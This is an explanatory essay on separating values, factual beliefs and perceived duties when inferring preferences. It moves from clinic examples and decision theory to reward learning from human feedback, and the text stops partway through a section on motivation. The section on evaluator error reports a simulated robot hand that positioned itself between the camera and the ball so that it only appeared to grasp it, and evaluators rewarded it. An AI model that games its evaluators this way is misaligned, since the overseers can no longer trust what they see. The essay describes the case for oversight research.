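# Separating values, factual beliefs and perceived duties in models of preference

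## What is the difference between a value, a factual belief and a perceived duty?

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. It usually reflects a mixture of what the person cares about, what they believe about the facts, and sometimes what they think they are obliged to do. Moral philosophers separate these when they explain why people act. Decision theorists, who study how a person should choose when the results are uncertain, represent beliefs and values separately in their mathematics. The separation matters in practice whenever someone collects answers and acts on the total, as pollsters, economists and election officials do, and as companies do when they train AI models on people's ratings. The total usually doesn't show what produced the answers.

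Suppose a clinic for serious illnesses asks three people whether its staff should tell patients their odds of survival without being asked. All three say no.

Fiona thinks patients ought to know where they stand. But she believes that hearing the odds shortens lives, because some patients who get a bad number give up on treatment. Victor believes nothing of the kind. He holds that peace of mind is worth more to a very ill person than knowledge. Dora, a nurse at the clinic, would like patients to know, and she doesn't think the news would kill anyone. She says no because she thinks a rule of her profession forbids staff to volunteer a prognosis. (The initials may help: Fiona's answer turns on a fact, Victor's on a value, Dora's on a duty.)

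Victor's concern for peace of mind is a value, something a person cares about for its own sake and would still care about after their factual beliefs were corrected. Fiona's view about shortened lives is a factual belief, a view about how the world is or what an option would lead to, and it can be true or false. Dora has a perceived duty, which means she sees herself as having an obligation, whether or not she really has one. A person can perceive a duty without wanting to do what it requires, and Dora doesn't want to.

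The technical use of "preference" differs from the ordinary one. Many people would say that Dora *prefers* telling patients but feels bound not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which leaves open whether duties count towards it. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that in economics they must. Economists assume that preferences, together with beliefs and the available options, determine what a person chooses. That assumption would fail if Dora's preferences left out a moral commitment that affects her choices. The wide sense, which includes such commitments, is the useful one for comparing answers. In this sense Dora prefers silence just as Victor does, so the word doesn't distinguish between them.

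Fiona's case is complicated in a different way. If she could choose the outcome directly, she would have the patient know the odds and live just as long, but when asked to choose a policy, she chooses not telling patients the odds. As Hausman explains, preferences among actions depend on preferences among their consequences and on beliefs about how probable those consequences are.

### What would change each answer

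Since the three answers are identical, we can tell them apart by asking what would change them. If a large and careful trial found that patients who hear their odds live just as long as those who don't, only Fiona would change her answer to yes. If instead the professional body released nurses and doctors from the rule, only Dora would change hers, and Victor would say no in either case.

These tests give less clear results with real people, who can keep a factual belief despite the evidence against it. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, describe a man who watches enormous black clouds approach, admits it looks like rain, and remains sure it will stay dry. Fiona could treat the trial the same way. So the test has to be what she would answer if she came to believe that the odds do no harm. Showing her a study is only one way to find out, and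 perhaps a poor one.

Evidence can also change a perceived duty when it is about whether the duty exists. Dora ignores the survival trial, but she would change her answer at once if someone showed her that she had misread the rulebook and there was no such rule. Her perceived duty depends on the factual belief that the rule exists. Correcting that belief would show her that she never had the duty, which is different from releasing her from a duty she had.

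Victor also has a factual belief, that hearing their odds without asking disturbs people. If patients turned out to grow calmer on hearing them, he would have no reason left to say no. Nobody in the example doubts that the news is distressing, so this belief doesn't explain why he disagrees with anyone. Even if he gave it up and changed his answer, he would still rank peace of mind above knowledge. That ranking is his value, and his "no" followed from applying it to the facts as he saw them.

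### Means and ends

Fiona wants silence only because of what she thinks it prevents. Philosophers call such a desire instrumental. A desire is intrinsic if the person wants the thing at least partly for its own sake. Someone can want the same thing in both ways. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

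The practical method is to keep asking what a person wants something for. If Victor replies that calm patients recover faster, he wants peace of mind at least partly as a means to recovery, and his answer rests on a medical claim as open to refutation as Fiona's. If he replies that he doesn't want it for anything else, peace of mind is one of his values.

Someone who cares about honesty might want staff to tell patients the odds without being asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire calls this a realizer desire. It resembles an instrumental desire, but telling the patient is an instance of honesty, not a way to cause honesty later. Evidence about survival wouldn't change the desire, but an argument that silence isn't dishonest when nobody has asked might.

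The word "value" has a second use that can cause confusion. Moral philosophers often use "intrinsic value" to mean the value that a thing has "in itself", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) puts it. Victor's value, by contrast, is a fact about him, and would remain so even if peace of mind had no worth.

### What people mean by "I have to"

Dora's "no" could come from at least three sources, all of which people commonly call duty. She may think a rule applies to her but have no opinion on whether it is a good one. She may be morally convinced that volunteering a prognosis wrongs the patient, regardless of the rules. Or she may dread what senior colleagues would think of her.

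Withdrawing the rule separates these cases. If Dora was following the rule, she changes her answer the same day. If she has a moral conviction, she doesn't, because she never thought the professional body had the power to decide what was right. If she is frightened, she checks whether her colleagues have changed their minds, and would happily tell patients if she were sure nobody would find out.

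Psychologists have evidence for a divide of this sort. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on attitudes that people see as matters of right and wrong. People regard these attitudes as universally and objectively true, and authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on them. This is a general tendency, so one person's stubbornness doesn't establish that they hold a moral conviction. An older line of work, which *Representations of moral violations* traces to the psychologist Elliot Turiel, contrasts breaches of morality with breaches of convention. People treat moral breaches as wrong in all times and places, and as less dependent on an authority or an agreed rule.

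Fear of disapproval is a value (Dora's comfort, or her standing on the ward) combined with a factual belief (that colleagues would think badly of her), rather than a perceived duty. If she became convinced that they would approve, she would have no reason left to hold back.

Moral conviction is harder to classify because, like Victor's value, it stays the same under both the survival trial and the release. Dora's conviction differs from Victor's value because she would still *like* patients to know, while Victor has no such wish. When a person's conviction and wants favor the same answer, the tests can't show which one produced it.

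### Expected utility

Decision theorists have a standard way to write down how beliefs and values combine. They assign each outcome a number, its utility, which represents how strongly the person ranks it. They assign each outcome a probability as well, given the action. On the usual reading this is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the person thinks the outcome is, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, nothing in the mathematics forces that reading. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

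$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here *A* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P* is the probability of an outcome if the person does *A*, and *U* is the utility of that outcome. Under the theory, the person should choose the action with the highest total.

Suppose that silence never shortens a life, and give Fiona and Victor these utilities:

| What happens to the patient | Fiona | Victor |
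|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds, lives as long as otherwise | 10 | 4 |
| Doesn't know, lives as long as otherwise | 6 | 10 |
| Knows the odds, dies early | 0 | 0 |

Fiona thinks there is an even chance that hearing the odds brings an early death. For her, telling comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and silence comes to 6, so she says no. The trial lowers her probability of an early death to zero. Telling now comes to 10, so she says yes, although the numbers in her column have not changed. (She switches when her probability of an early death falls below 0.4.) For Victor, silence comes to 10 and telling comes to at most 4, even if he is certain that it harms nobody, so no evidence about survival will change his answer.

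The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If Fiona's 6 were a 4, she would rank the three outcomes in the same order, but with her original fears she would now favour telling, by 5 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual method of determining the sizes, which is to offer the person gambles. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Fiona's 6 means that she finds getting the middle outcome for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of her best outcome and a 40% chance of her worst.

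The top and bottom of the scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Fiona's scale could run from 1 to 5 without changing any decision. So the 10 in her column and the 10 in Victor's don't stand for the same amount of anything, and adding them would require a further assumption about how to compare two people.

The calculation also explains why wanting and believing are so easy to confuse. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, point out that on the standard picture, the desire for anything that could turn out in several ways already includes beliefs as weights. Only the desire for a completely specified outcome is free of them. The answer to "Do you want staff to tell patients?" therefore depends partly on beliefs about what would happen if they did.

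The table has no column for Dora. If she has Fiona's utilities and no fear of early deaths, the calculation gives 10 for telling and 6 for silence, but she still says no. A modeller could reproduce her answer by lowering the score of any outcome in which she breaks the rule, but that would treat her obligation as a distaste for telling patients, and she has no such distaste.

### Direction of fit

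Philosophers have another way of separating beliefs from desires, which doesn't need numbers and comes from an example by Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

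A belief is wrong if it doesn't match the world, but a desire can go unmet without being wrong. If Victor wants the patients on a ward to be calm and they are frightened, his desire isn't mistaken, and it gives him a reason to calm them. Philosophers call this difference the direction of fit.

Defining belief and desire by their direction of fit has proved difficult. Michael Smith's well-known attempt is causal. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire for it tends to last and to dispose the person to bring it about. *A State of Besire* (2021) notes that others prefer a normative reading, on which the two states differ in how they ought to behave. Sobel and Copp object to both. A driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could reply that only perceptions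 the driver accepts as accurate count, but accepting a perception as accurate is itself a belief, so the definition would be circular. A fair-weather fan is also a problem for Smith, because she really does want her team to win but stops wanting it as soon as they start losing. These objections are strong against direction of fit as a theory of what beliefs and desires *are*, but weaker against it as a rough way of sorting clear cases. Sobel and Copp themselves agree that different norms govern belief and desire.

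Dora's judgement that she must not tell is an unclear case because it resembles both lists. She can get it wrong, as the detective can with his list, because she may have misread the rule or the rule may have no real authority over her. But it also guides what she does, as the shopping list does, and if a colleague blurts out a prognosis, Dora concludes that the colleague made a mistake and keeps her view of the duty.

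Some theorists group obligations with desires. Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, discusses a design for artificial agents that reason from beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. He lists obligations with desires and intentions, as things the world is supposed to come to match. The design still keeps obligations in a separate component, so that an agent's obligations can conflict with its desires and a priority ordering can determine which take precedence.

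That classification doesn't explain how a judgement like Dora's gets her to act. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Direction of Fit* (2013), some philosophers have hoped to use direction of fit to support David Hume's claim that no moral belief can move anyone without the help of a desire. If Hume is right, Dora must have some desire that her account of herself leaves out, perhaps a desire to keep to the rules. Others, including T. M. Scanlon and John McDowell, think that judging an act good or obligatory can lead a person to do it without any prior desire. Another proposal is that a single state, the "besire", has both directions of fit. Philosophers still disagree about what a judgement of duty is.

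## Can choices alone show what someone values and what they believe?

We could calculate Fiona's answer because the example included her probabilities and utilities. An observer usually has only the answer, or at best a long record of answers, and must infer the probabilities and utilities from that. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seemed to guarantee that this is possible for anyone whose choices are consistent enough.

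Savage's person chooses among acts. An act gives a consequence for each state of the world, and the person doesn't know which state is the true one. A bet on rain is an act that pays £10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Savage listed conditions on choices among acts, for example that someone who prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h* also prefers *f* to *h*. He proved that anyone who meets all of them chooses as if they had one probability for each state and one utility for each consequence, and maximised expected utility. With a finite number of states, they prefer act *f* to act *g* exactly when

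$$\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s)) > \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(g(s))$$

Here *p(s)* is the probability of state *s*, and *f(s)* is the outcome of act *f* in that state. As the theorem is usually stated, only one set of probabilities and one set of utilities fit a given person's choices, apart from the arbitrary top and bottom of the utility scale. That would mean someone could find out both what a person believes and what they value by offering them enough bets.

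However, the formula is based on the assumption that *u* depends only on the consequence, so £10 has the same utility whether or not it rains. Savage's probabilities are unique only under this assumption. Many people have state-dependent utility, meaning that how much they value something depends on the state in which they receive it.

### The same bets from different beliefs

Write *u(s, x)* for the utility of receiving *x* in state *s*, and take any other probabilities *q*, provided that *p* and *q* both give every state some chance. Then

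$$p(s)\,u(s,x)=q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x)\right]$$

The right-hand side only multiplies and divides by *q(s)*, so the total for every act stays the same. But it describes a different person, with beliefs *q* and utilities that offset the change in beliefs.

Suppose Ruth thinks rain and sun are equally likely. She cycles to work but needs a taxi when it rains, so a pound is worth twice as much to her in the rain. Saul thinks rain is twice as likely as sun and values a pound the same in either.

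| | Ruth | Saul |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Utility of £1 in rain | 2 | 1 |
| **Probability × utility, rain** | **1** | **2/3** |
| Probability of sun | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Utility of £1 in sun | 1 | 1 |
| **Probability × utility, sun** | **1/2** | **1/3** |

Ruth and Saul both give a pound in the rain twice the weight of a pound in the sun. If they can choose between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £15 if it's sunny, the weighted payoffs are 10 and 7.5 for Ruth and about 6.7 and 5 for Saul, so both take the rain ticket. Both switch when the prize for sun passes £20. They would make the same choice on any bet on the weather, so Savage's method assigns Saul's probabilities to both of them, which is correct for Saul and wrong for Ruth. Ruth's choices meet all of Savage's conditions, so an observer can't detect the error from them.

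Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a version of an example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane that uses two currencies. One crown will buy one florin if a certain event happens, and half a florin if it doesn't. A trader is indifferent between winning a crown if the event happens and winning a crown if it doesn't, so Savage's method gives the event a probability of 1/2. If the prize is a florin instead, it is worth one crown if the event happens and two crowns if it doesn't. She would then rather bet against the event (at least for small sums), and the same method gives it a probability of 1/3, though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. Since the exchange rate varies, crowns and florins can't both keep a constant value for her, and her bets don't show which of them does, if either.

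Someone who only wants to predict more bets of the same kind doesn't need to separate beliefs from values, because Ruth and Saul will keep making the same bets as each other. But if Ruth is a meteorologist and we want her forecast, we need to know what she believes.

### Mr. Smith's bets

The best-known example comes from a letter from the mathematician Robert Aumann to Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015), Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his opinion of her chances before she agrees to the operation. A decision theorist offers to find out what he believes by having him bet on the result.

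If Smith's grief after his wife's death would make money worth half as much to him, he is in Ruth's position. He thinks the operation is as likely to succeed as to fail, but he bets as if success were twice as likely as failure, so his wife hears that her chances are two in three. If he would be so devastated that money no longer mattered to him, he won't give up anything for a bet on failure, so the theorist concludes that he thinks failure is impossible. In both cases, Smith's choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions.

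Other reactions can at least be detected in Smith's choices. Suppose his wife's death would make him more cautious about money, so that the utility of *x* would be √*x* instead of *x*. He thinks she has a one-in-two chance of dying. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on some one-in-ten event that can occur only if she lives than on her death. For a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death. This violates Savage's condition that the size of the prize can't affect which event a person prefers to bet on. If widowhood would instead make Smith an ascetic who wants less money rather than more, he would violate another of Savage's conditions. In both cases the theorist gets no usable probabilities from his choices, although he has definite ones and isn't irrational.

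Savage replied that the consequences needed a fuller description. Smith wins either £50 with his wife alive or £50 with his wife dead, and these can have different utilities without any utility depending on the state. Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require Smith to rank impossible acts, such as one that delivers £50 with his wife alive even when the operation has killed her. The fuller description would also rule out state-dependent utility by definition, and insurance economists need the idea when they study people whose use for money changes with their health. Savage himself thought the problem serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2023, *Belief identification by proxy*).

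### Asking about more than bets

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, proposed collecting a second set of answers, in which the person ranks lotteries over pairs of a prize and a state, with the probability of each state given. In their example, a football fan compares watching a match in an open stadium, with a 15% chance of rain and an 85% chance of good weather, with watching it at home on television under the same chances. Because the probability of rain is given, the fan's own opinion about the weather doesn't affect the answer, which depends only on utilities.

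We can follow the method with Ruth. Her bets show only the products of probability and utility, 1 for a pound in the rain and 1/2 for a pound in the sun. Her answers about the hypothetical lotteries show the utilities by themselves, 2 and 1. Dividing the first pair by the second gives 1/2 and 1/2, which are her probabilities. (If the results don't add up to 1, we rescale them until they do.)

The division makes sense only if the two sets of answers come from the same values, so Karni and Schmeidler add a consistency axiom. Roughly, when two options differ only in what happens in one state, Ruth must rank them the same way in her bets as in the hypothetical lotteries. They prove that her probabilities are unique if this axiom and the standard conditions on each set of answers hold, and if in every state there is something she cares about. A devastated Smith doesn't meet that last condition.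 His answers would show that he bets as he does because money would mean nothing to him, not because he thinks failure impossible, but they still wouldn't show how likely he thinks failure is.

But some of the rankings can't be choices. The fan must also compare being in the stadium when it rains with being at home when the sun shines, and nobody can offer that choice, because it would mean choosing the weather. Karni and Schmeidler admit that such a situation is hard to imagine, though they think the comparison is conceivable. They point out that someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land does choose between different probabilities of surviving. In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind published a more modest method that used only comparisons under the same stipulated probabilities. Those comparisons do correspond to choices the person would make if they believed the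 stipulated probabilities. But Baccelli reports that later work proved the comparisons aren't enough to determine the person's actual beliefs.

Baccelli argues that any complete solution will have to use preferences that go beyond choices, at least where the person can't influence the relevant events. Downhearted Smith makes the same choices as a man who would value money equally whether or not his wife survived but is more hopeful that she will, so more choices of that kind can't distinguish the two. Even the assumption that utility is state-independent goes beyond choices, because it amounts to saying that Smith is indifferent between £50 with his wife alive and £50 with his wife dead, which no choice could express.

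### Identifying beliefs from choices with added assumptions

Several economists have tried to recover beliefs from choices anyway. Starting in 1961, Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence the event they bet on. An archer can miss on purpose when he stands to gain from a miss, so the probability of a hit depends on the bet. Under suitable assumptions, that variation is enough to separate his beliefs from his values. Smith has no influence over the operation, so his choices don't provide this variation.

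Baccelli later showed that nobody needs to influence anything if the person departs from expected utility in the right way. Some economists model a person who has several probability estimates and judges each act by whichever estimate makes it look worst. Suppose Tess has two estimates for rain, 1/3 and 2/3. She judges a bet on rain by the first and a bet on sun by the second. To redescribe her as we redescribed Ruth, we would multiply all her probabilities of rain by some number *a* and all her probabilities of sun by some number *b*, and divide the corresponding utilities by the same numbers. Each new estimate must still add up to 1:

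$$\tfrac{1}{3}a+\tfrac{2}{3}b=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{2}{3}a+\tfrac{1}{3}b=1$$

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1, which leaves the description of Tess unchanged. Ruth has only one estimate, so she has one equation, ½*a* + ½*b* = 1, with infinitely many solutions. One of them, *a* = 4/3 and *b* = 2/3, redescribes her as Saul. Baccelli's general result is that the redescription fails when the person has at least as many independent estimates as there are states.

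His proof also assumes that the person gives every state a probability above zero, and that a pound in the rain has the same utility whichever bet it came from. The second assumption is weaker than state-independence, but choices can't establish it either. Baccelli still concludes that choices don't determine the probabilities of a person who does maximise expected utility, which many theorists regard as the standard of rationality. He also warns that sets of estimates like Tess's may reflect more than beliefs. If she bets cautiously because she dislikes uncertainty, her two estimates reflect that dislike too.

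Tsakas keeps expected utility and changes what the person bets on. A neurological disease has paralysed a man, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, this would mean she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money far more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her.

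So Tsakas enters the husband in a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. The wife bets on which one he received, first on the supposition that he recovers and then on the supposition that he doesn't. Say her bets give a probability of 0.8 for the drug if he recovers and 0.4 if he stays paralysed. If *λ* is her probability of recovery once he is in the trial, the two must average out to the known 50%:

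$$0.8\lambda+0.4(1-\lambda)=0.5$$

This gives *λ* = 0.25. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Since the chance of the placebo is 0.5, her probability of recovery given the placebo is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. A placebo makes no difference to his health, so her probability of recovery before anyone mentioned a trial was also 10%, not the 90% inferred from the insurance policy. With that probability, her indifference about the policy implies that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he doesn't.

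The method works only if the wife doesn't care which treatment her husband had once she knows whether he recovered. If she dreads the drug's side effects, her bets on the treatment aren't a reliable guide to her beliefs, just as Smith's bets on the operation weren't. She must also accept the 50% figure, believe that the placebo does nothing, and believe that the drug affects recovery. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can sometimes refute the first three of these assumptions but never verify them. He compares his proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, where researchers replace an assumption they can't defend with one they can. It does seem much more plausible that a wife doesn't care about the treatment itself than that she doesn't care about her husband's health. But Baccelli's earlier argument still holds, because we can't learn from her choices alone that she is indifferent to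 the treatment.

### Goals and planning in machine learning

Computer scientists face the same problem when they try to give a system a person's goals by observing the person's behaviour. They represent the goals as a reward function, which a learning system uses to score what happens. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) treated behaviour as the result of a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns goals into actions, including the person's mistakes and biases. They proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine either the reward function or the planner.

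Suppose a man keeps losing at cards. He may be trying to win and doing it badly, or trying to lose and doing it well. He may also have no goals and play out of habit. All three descriptions predict every card he plays. Ruth and Saul both maximised expected utility. This result drops that restriction, so the range of possible explanations is much wider.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that accepting the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. A description of someone who wants to do exactly what he does, and does it perfectly, will probably be shorter than a true description, which has to include his errors. They concluded that an observer needs assumptions about how people fall short of their goals, and that more data on behaviour won't supply these.

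### Choosing between partial trajectories

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how much an observer can recover after making such an assumption. They study a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and the system learns a reward function from their choices. Each clip is a partial trajectory, a sequence of states and actions that leaves out what happens afterwards. The learner assumes that people score each clip and tend to choose the one with the higher score, so what it learns depends on what it assumes the score measures.

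The simplest score is the partial return, which adds up the rewards inside the clip:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *T* is the length of the clip. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. In clip A the robot takes one step to the left edge of a grid. In clip B it takes two steps towards the treasure. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so a person who scored clips by partial return would choose A whatever they believed about the grid. This is implausible because most people would consider which clip leaves the robot better placed.

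Knox and colleagues proposed a second score, the cumulative advantage, which adds up how good each action was compared with the best one available:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[Q_*(s_t,a_t)-V_*(s_t)\right]$$

*V\** is the total future reward from a state under the best possible behaviour, and *Q\** is the same total if the robot first takes action *a*. This score does depend on beliefs. A person who thinks that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right next to the treasure, will choose A. If the grid doesn't wrap around, a learner that models it correctly and assumes the person does too can explain the choice only by inferring a large reward on the left. It then treats the person's mistake as one of their goals and sends the robot into the wall.

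Marklund and Van Roy prefer the bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The extra term is the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow from the clip's final state, and this estimate may be wrong. Suppose the person who expects the grid to wrap around estimates 8 for the left edge and 6 for the end of clip B. Then A scores 7 and B scores 4. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end might estimate only 3 for it, which lowers A's score to 2, so that person chooses B. The learner can attribute the difference between these two people to *V* and give both the same *r*.

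#### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general result from two axioms. The first is that, for some reward function, the person prefers whichever complete, endless future (or gamble over such futures) has the higher expected total reward as the discount on later rewards shrinks to nothing. The second is that the person imagines how the robot will go on behaving and how the world will respond, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future that starts with that clip and continues as they imagine. The starting point of the imagined future must also eventually stop mattering, so that each clip affects only the short run.

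These axioms imply that some pair (*r*, *V*) fits the person's choices between clips, and that in *every* pair that fits them, *r* gives the person's true ranking of complete futures. The second result rules out the kind of redescription that turned Ruth into Saul. The person's picture of the future can change *r* only by adding the same constant to every reward, which doesn't alter the ranking. Everything else in that picture goes into *V*.

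We can see why by comparing two clips that end in the same state. The person choosing between them has the same estimate of the future for both, so the estimates cancel out and the choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips. Watching someone act doesn't give us this comparison. A clip shows what happened as well as what the robot did, and Marklund and Van Roy say their result relies heavily on this.

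The theorem isolates the goals, but the estimate *V* still mixes goals with beliefs, because a person puts a high value on the left edge only if they believe it is close to the treasure *and* want the treasure. Bradley and List made the same point about desires for anything uncertain.

#### Two simulated people

To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One believes the walls are solid. The other believes the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so puts a high value on all the corners. Each compares random clips of three states. The more a clip's bootstrapped return exceeds the other's, the more likely they are to choose it. This probability follows a standard S-shaped curve, so they sometimes choose the clip with the lower return.

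The learner recovered the same reward function from both people. In a world of only 25 squares, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the estimates of the future by 2, 4 and 8. Learning sped up when they showed only pairs of clips that ended in the same state.

These simulated people choose by exactly the rule the learner assumes, so the experiment shows that the calculation works but not that real people choose this way. Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when the rule is wrong. The table shows their results on whether a learner with unlimited data ends up with the person's real goals.

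| How the person scores clips | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner can also fit people who use the partial return, because it can set *V* to zero everywhere. A learner that assumes the partial return can rank actions wrongly when people also consider what happens after the clip. Suppose action *a* earns nothing and action *b* earns 0.5, but the clip with *a* happens to end somewhere the person values at 1 and the clip with *b* somewhere they value at −1. The person chooses the clip with *a*, because its total is 1 and the other's is −0.5. If this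 pair appears often enough in the training data, the partial-return learner will rank *a* above *b*, even if the person's estimates of the future were right.

No learner in the table can recover the goals of someone who has false beliefs and scores clips by cumulative advantage. So separating goals from beliefs depends on the assumption about how people choose, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The theorem also applies only if the person's goals concern things the clips show. It allows for random errors around a stable preference, but not for a preference that depends on how someone asks the question.

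The model has two parts, *r* and *V*, and neither represents duty. Suppose Dora compares two clips of an AI assistant talking to a patient. Both end in the same state, but in one the assistant volunteers the odds of survival. She chooses the other clip because she thinks a rule forbids volunteering them. The estimates of the future cancel out, so the learner has to attribute her choice to *r* and wrongly infers that she is against patients knowing their odds. If the professional body then withdrew the rule, the learned reward function would still penalise volunteering the odds.

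### When the evaluator is wrong about what happened

People can be wrong about what happens in the clip itself, as well as about what will happen after it. In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding it, and the evaluators gave it good marks. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such marks as ratings of what the evaluator believed had happened. If we know that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, we can tell from the good marks that they want the ball grasped.

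Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The true worth of a stretch of behaviour *ξ*, by the evaluator's own standards, is

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega)$$

where *λ* is how far feature *ω* is really present and *R* is how much the evaluator likes that feature. The mark they give depends on what they observed, *o*, and on how far they *believe* each feature is present, which is *ε*:

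$$G_O(o)=\sum_{\omega}\varepsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega)$$

The likings *R* are the same in both formulas, so a learner given *ε* can work out *R* from the marks and then use *R* to score what the system really did.

Even if the learner has full information about the evaluator's beliefs, the marks may leave *R* ambiguous. Suppose that whenever the evaluator believes the hand grasped the ball, they also believe it moved gently, and that they always give these videos 5. Together the two features are worth 5, but grasping might be worth 5 and gentleness 0, or grasping 1 and gentleness 4. If the robot can also grasp the ball roughly, these marks don't determine how to score a rough grasp. The evaluator's mark for one video in which they believe they saw a rough grasp would resolve the ambiguity. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations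 linearly span every combination of features that can really occur.

The more serious difficulty is that the learner has to get *ε* from somewhere other than the marks, because an evaluator who wants the ball grasped and misreads the video gives the same high mark as one who reads it correctly and likes to see a hand in front of a ball. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features the person thinks in. They prove that an approximate model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of worth and marks that the true one allows, and if the ambiguity disappears in the approximate model. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, hoping that a person's features are simple combinations of the features the AI model uses. This is a proposal for experiments, and their own results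 are mathematical.

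## Is a judgement of duty a desire, a belief or something else?

The learner that watched Dora choose between clips had one place for goals and one for estimates of the future, and it wrongly recorded her duty as a goal. Whether her duty belonged somewhere else depends on what sort of mental state a judgement of duty is. Much of the debate goes back to David Hume, who wrote that reason is "the slave of the passions". In *Desire as belief II* (1996), the philosopher David Lewis takes Hume's "passions" to include every kind of desire, however calm, and his "reason" to be whatever regulates belief. On this reading, Hume held that people do what they believe will serve their desires, so a belief can't move someone who wants nothing. Philosophers call this the Humean theory of motivation. *A treatise of humean nature* defends a strong version, on which reasoning can give someone a new desire only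 if it starts from a desire they already have.

Duty looks like an exception. In *Desire as belief* (1988), Lewis describes a philosophy department that must hire either Neiss, your affable old friend, or Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered, although you would hate to have him as a colleague. Your belief seems to have overridden your desires. Lewis, who was a Humean, replies that some desires are warm and others cold. You look forward to working with Neiss, so that desire is warm. Your desire to hire the best candidate is cold, but it can still move you. A Humean must suppose that Dora has a hidden desire to keep to the rules, and that desire could be cold too.

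This reply lets a Humean call anything that moves a person a desire, which may seem too convenient. But it still commits the Humean to the claim that a person could share all of Dora's beliefs, including the belief that she has a duty, and not be moved at all.

### Seeing a duty and feeling no pull

Suppose the clinic also has a rule that staff must answer truthfully when a patient asks for her odds. A patient asks a nurse named Colm at the end of his long shift. He thinks "I must tell her", and means it, but he feels no pull to do so and goes home without telling her.

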